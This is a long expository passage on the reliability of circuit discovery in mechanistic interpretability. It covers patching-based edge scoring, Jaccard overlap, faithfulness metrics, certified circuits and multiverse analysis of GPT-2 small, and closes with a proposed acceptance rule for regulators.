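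To find a circuit, a researcher starts with pairs of prompts. In a standard task called indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt x might be "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". In the corrupted prompt x′, Lucy gives the ball instead, so no name is repeated and the prompt gives no reason to prefer "Anna" to "Tom". The researcher also chooses a measure of the output, Y, such as the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom".

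The next step is to score every edge e. The researcher runs the clean prompt normally, then runs it again with the activation on that edge replaced by its value under the corrupted prompt. The effect score is the difference:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e set to its value under x′) − Y(x)

If Anna's lead falls from 3 to 1, the score is −2. The researcher averages the scores over n pairs of prompts, Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′), and ranks the edges by the absolute value of this average. They keep the edges above a cut-off, drop any that no longer connect to the rest, and call what remains the circuit.

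Computing exact scores for 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small would take about 65 million runs of the model, so researchers often use edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's sensitivity to it (the gradient). A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. Another method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output.

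The usual measure of overlap between two circuits with edge sets E₁ and E₂ is the Jaccard index:

J(E₁, E₂) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. Two 20-edge circuits that share 10 edges have an index of 10/30, or 0.33, so the index can look low even when half of each circuit's edges match.

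### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like an average in a survey. They used GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt.

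To measure sampling noise, they made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset. A bootstrap resample draws as many prompts as the original dataset has, with replacement, so it repeats some and omits about 37%. They ran the whole pipeline on each resample and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets for the same task.

| Task and model | Bootstrap resamples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
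|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The mean overlap was 0.561 under resampling and 0.799 under paraphrase. The second average leaves out subject-verb agreement, because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations that had both tests, the averages were 0.43 and 0.80, a wider gap. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.43 share 60% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an overlap of 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one combination reached that level under resampling, and its circuit had a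 single edge under the usual settings.

Resampling changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because a bootstrap resample is supposed to imitate a new dataset. The conditions probably differed in other ways too. On IOI, the Llama circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model's answer on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for those from new datasets. Circuits that reproduce the model this poorly may vary more than those that reproduce it well.

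Part of the instability comes from variation in the effect scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact score of an edge varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about 10% of the mean. An error of that size hardly matters for an edge far above the cut-off, but it can move an edge close to the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

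Changing the settings can alter circuits more than changing the data. In the instruction-trained Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from seven configurations with the median circuit, the one most typical of the set. On Greater-Than, changing both how scores are averaged and the replacement activations cut the overlap to 0.086. On IOI, another configuration had an overlap of 0.071. These circuits were tiny, and the 0.071 overlap means that circuits of 9 and 6 edges shared one edge. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts.

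The results on GPT-2 small are better evidence that good circuits can differ. On IOI, a 5-edge circuit and a 20-edge circuit each matched the full model on about 90% of prompts, yet they had only one edge in common. However, three of the seven configurations returned the same 20 edges, so not every change of settings changes the circuit.

Overlap scores can also hide agreement about the most important edges. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the Greater-Than task and collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The circuits differed in many of the other 457 edges.

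### Unstable estimates and questions with no unique answer

Circuits might disagree for two reasons. The estimate may be unstable because the researcher used too few prompts or a poor approximation. Or the circuit may be non-identifiable, meaning that several circuits satisfy every criterion equally well and no amount of data of the same kind would single one out. Méloux and colleagues measured the first problem. They say their results are consistent with the second but don't prove it.

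A stable circuit can still be one of several that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a two-component network where testing more inputs could not show which circuit was right. This problem, called non-identifiability, is easiest to demonstrate in networks small enough to search completely. In an earlier study, Méloux and other colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. Larger models have too many possible circuits to search this way, so researchers have to test whether the different circuits they find do different things.

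### Faithfulness depends on the test

Faithfulness scores, which researchers can use to choose between two competing circuits, also depend on analysis choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices researchers make when they ablate parts of a model to test a circuit.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or SAE features |
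| What to replace | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only some |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. Varying those choices for three published circuits, including one for indirect object identification (IOI), often changed the faithfulness scores substantially.

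The choice of replacement activations changes what a circuit must do to pass a faithfulness test. Replacing everything outside the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with activations from a prompt with three different names removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the general grammar, so the circuit only has to supply the names. Replacing the same activations with zeros also removes the grammar, so the circuit has to work without it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

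Results can also depend on whether a test replaces nodes or edges. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tests it by replacing nodes. A node that isn't replaced sends its output along all its edges, including those outside the circuit, so the circuit's measured performance can depend partly on edges that its description leaves out.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing a circuit in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they took the edges that ACDC had selected under every condition they tried. With only those edges active, accuracy on a copying task was between 12% and 62%. With all the outgoing edges of the same nodes active, it was between 51% and 99%. The difference was largest in the largest model, at 85 percentage points. A researcher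 who used only the second, more lenient test on that model would have thought a very incomplete circuit was nearly perfect.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether circuits with different edges do different things. They used a task with no meaning, in which the model is given a sequence of words such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a control that mixed all four. The task was the same in every band, and the bands were matched for word length. They ran ACDC on three independent samples for each of the five conditions in all five models, which gave 75 circuits.

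The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by between 0.013 and 0.032, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. In the four larger models, rare words also produced larger circuits than common words. Even circuits from the same band differed a great deal, with average overlap falling from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest.

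To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges that appeared only in one band, then measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. They call the ratio transfer efficiency:

TE = average gain on other bands / gain on the band's own words

A ratio near 1 means the extra edges help equally on all bands, and a ratio near 0 means they help only on their own. The ratios ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by about one point.

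Adding the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions to the core also closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits in the four larger models. This suggests that the models contain several interchangeable routes. When either of two routes is enough, ACDC can remove one and keep the other, and a small difference in the prompts may determine which one it keeps.

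Repeated samples supported the same conclusion. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, but a circuit from one sample worked about as well on another sample's test data as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues also transferred activations between prompts, both within and between bands, at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the transferred activation at least 94% of the time in both cases.

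To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules as a positive control. One cue signalled that the model should copy an answer from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the ten, removing attention heads damaged only the copying rule and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised one, so the two rules used different parts of the network. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other.

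The control shows that the method can detect a sharp division of labour in a tiny network, but not that it would find a subtler one in an ordinary language model. The transfer test would often miss an advantage of less than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the test would not reveal whether two bands used the same edge at different positions.

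The extra edges did help their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. That evidence is weak for the three largest models, where the extra edges added less than half a point to accuracy under this harsher test, leaving almost nothing to compare. When they used average activations instead, transfer efficiency in the largest model was 66%, though the advantage for the band's own words was not statistically significant in any model.

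A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 points. The evidence still comes from one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. It shows that low overlap between circuits is poor evidence of different mechanisms, but it does not show that different circuits usually do the same thing.

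### Which variation can be reduced

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is a change in the circuit when the researcher draws new prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is a change in the circuit when the prompts follow a different template. Sample-wise variance is the variation in the same circuit's faithfulness score from prompt to prompt.

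A new scoring method called CEAP reduces resampling variance. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in equal steps and gives the gradient at each step the same weight, but an activation may change very little in one step and a lot in the next. CEAP therefore multiplies each gradient by the amount the activation changed in that step.

For example, suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.1 in one step and from 0.1 to 1 in the next. The output rises by 10 units per unit of activation in the first step and by 1 in the second, so its total change is 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9, or 1.9. CEAP gives this score. EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change, 1, by the average gradient, 5.5, so it overestimates the edge's effect almost threefold and could rank it above edges that matter more. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's underlying score always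 ranks the branches by their true effect, while the one behind EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

The comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG covered four models and three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found therefore comes from the scoring method, and better methods can remove it.

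Variance from rephrasing prompts was harder to reduce. In GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Training models to use fewer connections increased the overlap between templates, but it also increased the overlap between unrelated tasks by a comparable amount.

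This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over a mixture of templates can stay much the same even if each template has its own circuit. They also left subject-verb agreement out of their paraphrase test. A researcher who reports a stable circuit for a task may therefore be reporting an average that describes no single template well.

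Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. To show that this has consequences, they describe a case in which patching in a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones on another sentence. But the copying experiments showed that low overlap alone can't establish that two templates use different mechanisms. Transfer tests between the template groups would be better evidence.

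They judge sample-wise variance to be largely harmless because it mostly comes from how researchers calculate faithfulness. Unfaithfulness is U = |1 − Q′/Q|, where Q is the change in the output when the full model goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and Q′ is the change when only the circuit can respond. If Q is 0.8 and Q′ is 0.6, U is 0.25. If Q is 0.01 and Q′ is 0.21, U is 20, although the circuit is off by 0.2 in both cases. U can therefore be very large on prompts where the full model barely responds. On one prompt, U was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when the circuit included more edges.

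### Circuits with a stability guarantee

A researcher can keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes in the data, instead of measuring instability afterwards. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Circuits* with a procedure that works with any existing discovery method. They make 1,000 reduced copies of a dataset by deleting each example with probability p, then run the discovery method on each copy. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. They leave out the remaining components as undecided.

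The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that these decisions will not flip if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples. The reasoning is short. Changing r examples can only affect the runs that keep at least one of them, and all r are deleted with probability pʳ. The changes can therefore reduce a component's share of runs by at most 1 − pʳ. If the component started above τ, it still appears in a majority of runs as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. This gives the largest number of changes that the guarantee covers, rounded down to a whole number:

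r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For images, Anani and colleagues normally use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, meaning the guarantee covers a change to only one example. To cover five changes with the same τ, they would have to delete about 89% of the examples in each run, so stronger guarantees require large datasets. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as much computation as running the original method once, because the runs can reuse most of the calculations.

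The certified circuits were also smaller. For GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. In an image classifier, certified circuits scored 95% on ordinary photographs, compared with 83% for uncertified ones. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, while the full model scored 7%.

That last result is hard to read as evidence that the circuits explain the model, because a faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. The test runs each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The accuracy figures show that the circuits keep what they need to name the class, but not that they work the way the full model does.

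The guarantee also covers only changes to the data. A different scoring method or replacement activation could produce a different circuit that is also certified. And if every crocodile in the dataset is in water, a component that detects water may appear in every run and be certified.

### Two explanations of one network

Researchers can also study the same kind of model on the same task and disagree about what the network does. This happened with small networks trained on groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to predict from the first two.

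Two peer-reviewed papers from 2023 reached different conclusions about the same model and task, in which a network learns to combine rearrangements of objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues argued that the network relies on cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to third place form a coset.

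A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* by finding a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices rearrange them. With five objects, there can be five evenly spaced vectors, which change places just as the objects do. This explains why researchers could see matrices at work, and it also explains the cosets, because all the rearrangements that move one particular vector to the place of another form a coset.

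Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a trained network without trying every input. If the explanation misses something important, the minimum will be low or the calculation slow. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects, and the program ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This doesn't prove that none exists, and the team had more reason to look for a good proof of its own explanation.

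Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe both original papers as partially correct and cite the dispute as a reason to keep reviewing interpretability papers after publication. Rerunning either analysis on new data might not have revealed the problem, since matrices and cosets both correspond to real patterns in the network. The proofs were a stricter test because they required an explanation to account for the network's answers on all its inputs. But the combined explanation did not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of networks, so it may leave out part of how they work.

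## Multiverse analysis of an interpretability claim

Most tests of a circuit's stability change only the data, or one or two settings. In a multiverse analysis, researchers vary all the choices together. Psychologists developed the method for numerical results, such as the difference between two groups. Interpretability researchers have to adapt it, because their results are often statements about how a network works.

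### Running the whole grid

*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by reanalysing two studies of fertility and religion. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious when they were most fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. Steegen and colleagues found five data-preparation steps where the researchers could reasonably have chosen differently. For example, the researchers had counted days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile, but papers by the same lead researcher had used four other definitions. They had also counted women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, although some were presumably in relationships.

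The second study allowed five definitions of fertility, three ways to estimate when the next period would start, three ways to classify relationships, three rules about cycle length and two about uncertain dates, which gives 270 combinations. Sixty of these are inconsistent, for instance because they use a woman's reported cycle length in one step and her calculated cycle length in another. That leaves 210, compared with 120 for the first study.

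The original p-value for religiosity in the first study was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and the result for religiosity depended mainly on how the researchers defined fertility and how they classified the women who were dating. A clearer question about relationships would have settled that classification and cut the 210 combinations to 70. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse, and they recommend it when results vary widely and nobody can justify one option over another. They set no threshold for calling a finding robust.

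Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps. First, the researcher lists the reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. Second, the researcher runs them all and plots the results from lowest to highest as a specification curve, with marks under each result to show the choices behind it. Third, the researcher tests whether the curve as a whole could have come from chance.

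They tried this on a paper reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Varying five choices, including which storms to leave out and how to measure a name's femininity, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and most were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant. Critics of the original paper had published four letters, each objecting to a particular choice. Changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis made its result nonsignificant, so there was no need to decide who was right.

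The number 37 is hard to interpret alone because all the specifications use the same storms, so their results are correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which destroys any real link between names and deaths, and rerun all 1,728 specifications. After many shuffles, they can see how often chance produces a curve as extreme as the real one, judged for example by its median estimate or number of significant results. A researcher could test a set of probes the same way by shuffling the labels.

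Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used shuffling to account for having tested thousands of SAE features. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) uses it to correct the smallest p-value from many specifications. The paper cites a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. The researchers had tested many foods, and critics who shuffled the babies' sexes found that chance would produce a p-value that small among the tests about 28% of the time. The same correction would show that the best of 160 useless probes did no better than the best result expected by chance, but it would require retraining all 160 after each shuffle.

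### Flip rate and modal share

Circuits and features have no natural order from lowest to highest, so a researcher can't plot them on an ordinary curve. One solution is to turn each result into a short statement, such as "the model does this in its early layers", and count how often the statements agree. If N specifications each give a statement, and n_c of them give statement c, the flip rate is

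F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

This is the probability that two different specifications picked at random give different statements. The modal share, π* = max n_c / N, is the share of specifications that give the most common statement.

Suppose six of ten specifications locate a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and one in the middle. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 agree, so the flip rate is F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.60. The modal share is also 0.6, but only by coincidence. If the other four specifications all pointed to the late layers, the modal share would stay at 0.6 but the flip rate would fall to 0.53. If they gave four different statements, the flip rate would rise to 0.67.

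Both measures depend on how finely the researcher divides the statements. With two possible statements, the flip rate in a large grid can't go much above 0.5, while with nine it can reach about 0.89. Neither measure is the probability that a statement is true. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one. Some specifications may be better than others, and many may agree only because they are nearly the same analysis.

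### One task in GPT-2 small

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used these measures to ask whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same tool would describe it the same way. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale took every option from published code and published a fixed plan before the main run.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if all analysts choose alike |
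|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 0.59 |
| Method of replacing activations | 7 | 0.70 |
| Objective for scoring edges | 7 | 0.70 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 0.71 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 0.71 |
| Prompt template | 2 | 0.72 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 0.73 |

Two of the seven replacement methods do not use corrupted prompts, so the grid has 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of method and prompt type instead of 28. Combining these with the other options gives 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives always crashed because of an error in the software library, and Mahale excluded that objective rather than fix the error. That left 15,840 specifications, of which 8,279 (52%) produced no circuit that met the threshold.

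Mahale used fixed code to turn each of the other 7,561 circuits into a statement, because a language model would have added variation. The main version of the statement classifies the circuit as mostly in the early, middle or late layers and as sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possibilities.

The flip rate was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.725 to 0.738. The interval covers uncertainty only within this grid, not across other tasks or models. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41% of specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28%. Regardless of circuit size, 48% of the statements placed the circuit in early layers and 44% in late ones, so two analysts could easily contradict each other about where the model does this task.

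Agreeing on a metric helped more than agreeing on any other choice in the table, but still left a flip rate of 0.59. That figure mostly reflects comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output degrades when the circuit is removed. Comprehensiveness rejected only 13 of its 3,960 specifications, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, rejected 3,083. Because the calculation weights every pair of specifications equally, comprehensiveness supplies about 77% of the pairs behind the 0.59. A field that standardised on sufficiency might get a very different flip rate.

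### Circuit size

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which isn't in the table. The analysts in Mahale's grid don't choose the size directly, because the threshold rule sets it, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27, whether the statement included size or named only the layers. When the statement named only the layers but size varied, the rate was 0.57, so size also affects where a circuit seems to be.

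A circuit with thousands of edges touches almost every part of GPT-2 small. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges gave the most common statement, "distributed, in the early layers", and they make up most of the 3,107 circuits that gave it. Random sets of that many edges also gave only one statement. Under this program, the most common statement therefore largely reflects very large circuit size, and the apparent contradiction between early and late layers is mostly a difference between big and small circuits.

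The figure of 0.27, though, can understate how often analysts disagree. About nine in ten of the same-size pairs come from circuits with either 10 edges, where the flip rate was 0.45, or 10,000 edges, where it was zero. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more agree almost automatically, and without them the flip rate at a fixed size is about 0.45. So when circuits are small enough to support a specific claim about the model, two analysts with circuits of the same size would still disagree nearly half the time.

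Differences in circuit size also distort the measure of overlap. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001 even if one contains the other, and such pairs make up 18% of the total. The median index of 0.04 therefore overstates how much the circuits disagree.

Pooling circuits of different sizes even reversed the comparison with chance. Mahale built 1,000 random versions of the grid, each with circuits of the same sizes but randomly chosen edges. Their flip rate averaged 0.68, so the real circuits looked less stable than random ones. At a fixed size, the real circuits had a lower flip rate than the random ones (0.27 against 0.42), but between 500 and 2,000 edges the random circuits were more stable. Random edges spread evenly over the network, so once there are enough of them the program nearly always describes them the same way, and this kind of stability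 has no value as evidence. Mahale reports all these breakdowns rather than relying on the pooled figures.

The choices that most affected a circuit's size differed from the one that most affected the statement. The method of replacing activations and the type of corrupted prompt, acting together, explained 79% of the variation in size. The metric explained less than 1% of that variation but had the largest effect on the statement. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would therefore probably have standardised the replacement method and prompt type instead of the metric.

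The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller version on Pythia-160m, with 924 discovery runs and criteria for replication, but had not begun it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The 0.73 figure has so far been measured only for this task in GPT-2 small, and larger models could give higher or lower values.

### A rule for regulators

Mahale's interest in statements comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including an account of "the general logic of the AI system". The Act doesn't ask for circuits, but a company might offer one as part of its explanation. Mahale proposes that a regulator accept such a claim only if

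π* ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With α at 0.05, 95% of specifications have to give the same statement. The company would declare its choices and options with a citation for each, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report the modal share, the flip rate and the number of specifications that failed. The regulator would not have to decide which specification is correct.

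Mahale's circuits have a modal share of 0.41, far below all three tolerances in the plan (0.95, 0.90 and 0.80), so they fail at each one. A simpler statement, written for a person affected by an automated decision, had only two possible versions, but it also failed, with a modal share of 0.73.

A company could pass the rule without explaining much. In Mahale's data, an analyst who used only 10,000-edge circuits would get a modal share of 100%, because those circuits all lead to the same statement. A vaguer statement would also pass more easily. The rule needs some test of whether the statement is informative. Comparison with random circuits would be one such test, because a statement that random edges also produce gives no information about the model.

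The modal share also leaves out failed specifications, since it counts only those that yield a circuit. If the 8,279 failures were included, the most common outcome would be no circuit, and the share of the most common statement would fall from 41% to 20%. Mahale asks companies to report the failures but does not include them in the calculation. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures are themselves a finding, because researchers often change settings until a complex method works and then don't mention the settings that failed.

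As written, the rule also lets the company file a different statement from the one that is common enough to pass. That is easy to fix, but choosing the tolerance is harder. If 80% of specifications agree, the flip rate is at least 0.32, and Mahale's plan treats anything above 0.20 as evidence of instability. At the loosest tolerance, the regulator could therefore accept a claim that counts as unstable in the study.

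### Whether the circuits are equivalent

None of this would matter much if the different circuits did the same thing, as those that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared mostly seemed to. Two analysts would then be describing interchangeable parts of one mechanism. Mahale's reply is that the circuits make different mistakes. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. To find out how much of this was chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

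κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measured kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

Kappa can be zero even when two circuits agree on most prompts. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.95², or 90.25%, of prompts and both are wrong on 0.05², or 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. This is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Two circuits that are each right half the time, with unrelated errors, also have a kappa of 0, although they agree on only 50% of prompts. Kappa therefore doesn't distinguish a pair of circuits that might well be interchangeable in practice from a pair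 that barely does the task.

Across Mahale's circuits, average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95% and agreement rose from 52% to 92%, while kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. The pooled agreement of 60% therefore mixes small circuits that often fail with large ones that mostly succeed. A third of the circuits have only 10 edges, and it makes little sense to ask whether those share a mechanism if they get half the answers wrong. They could enter the grid partly because comprehensiveness does not require a circuit to work alone.

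Mahale set out to answer the objection that the circuits are behaviourally identical, and the low kappa still shows they are not. If two circuits did exactly the same computation, they would fail on the same prompts and kappa would be close to 1. But the circuits could be different incomplete copies of one mechanism, each making its own errors because the rest of the network is disabled. Kappa is a poor test of this when the circuits are accurate, because there are few errors to compare. On 1,000 prompts, two circuits with 95% accuracy would each make 50 errors and would share only two or three by chance.

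A better test would keep only circuits that reproduce the full model well, then compare their outputs using continuous scores instead of marking them right or wrong. It could also add the edges found under one specification to a circuit found under another and check whether they help equally, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for words of different frequency. Until someone runs such a test, Mahale's study shows only that analysts would write different statements, not that the model has a separate mechanism for each one.

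Mahale also predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. They did when all sizes were pooled, with a flip rate of 0.73 for the statements and disagreement on 40% of prompts for the circuits. The gap of 0.33 was well above the planned threshold of 0.10. When size was held fixed, however, the gap was below the threshold at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the behaviour differed more than the statements. The prediction succeeded on the planned measure only because that measure combined circuits of very different sizes.

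### Who decides what is defensible

A researcher who runs a multiverse analysis no longer has to choose a single analysis but still chooses which ones go in the grid, as Simonsohn and colleagues accept. If two researchers largely agree on which specifications are valid, their curves will be similar even if they would have published different single results. If they disagree, the curves at least show that the dispute is about which specifications are valid. Rohrer and colleagues describe one such dispute, in which two teams ran specification curves on the same three surveys of adolescents. One team concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being was small. The other disputed some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative link between social media and well-being among girls.

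Adding unjustified options to a multiverse analysis can hide a real effect. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who treats five decisions as arbitrary when each has one right answer and one wrong one. The number of analyses grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and only 3% of them use the right option for all five decisions. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. An effect that appears only in the correct analyses would then barely show in the median result. A large multiverse also makes the mistake harder to catch, because thousands of analyses look thorough and few readers will check them one by one.

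Padding can also create agreement. In the toy example, six of ten specifications point to the early layers. Suppose those six all use the same method of replacing activations, and the researcher adds three trivial variants of that method that give the same results. The six become 24, and the modal share rises from 6/10 to 24/28, or 86%. The claim would now pass Mahale's rule at the loosest tolerance, with no new evidence about the model. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications for this reason, but deciding which ones are redundant also takes judgment.

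Even a grid built in good faith gives some options more weight than others. In Mahale's grid, each replacement method that uses corrupted prompts appears with four types of prompt, so it counts four times as much as a method that doesn't use them. Adding a method would lower the flip rate if all its specifications gave the most common statement. The measured rate is therefore not a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one because the software lacks some defensible methods from the literature.

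Taking options from published code, as Mahale did, makes it harder to invent options that favour a conclusion. But publication does not show that an option suits the task. One of Mahale's seven objectives did not run on the library's standard example.

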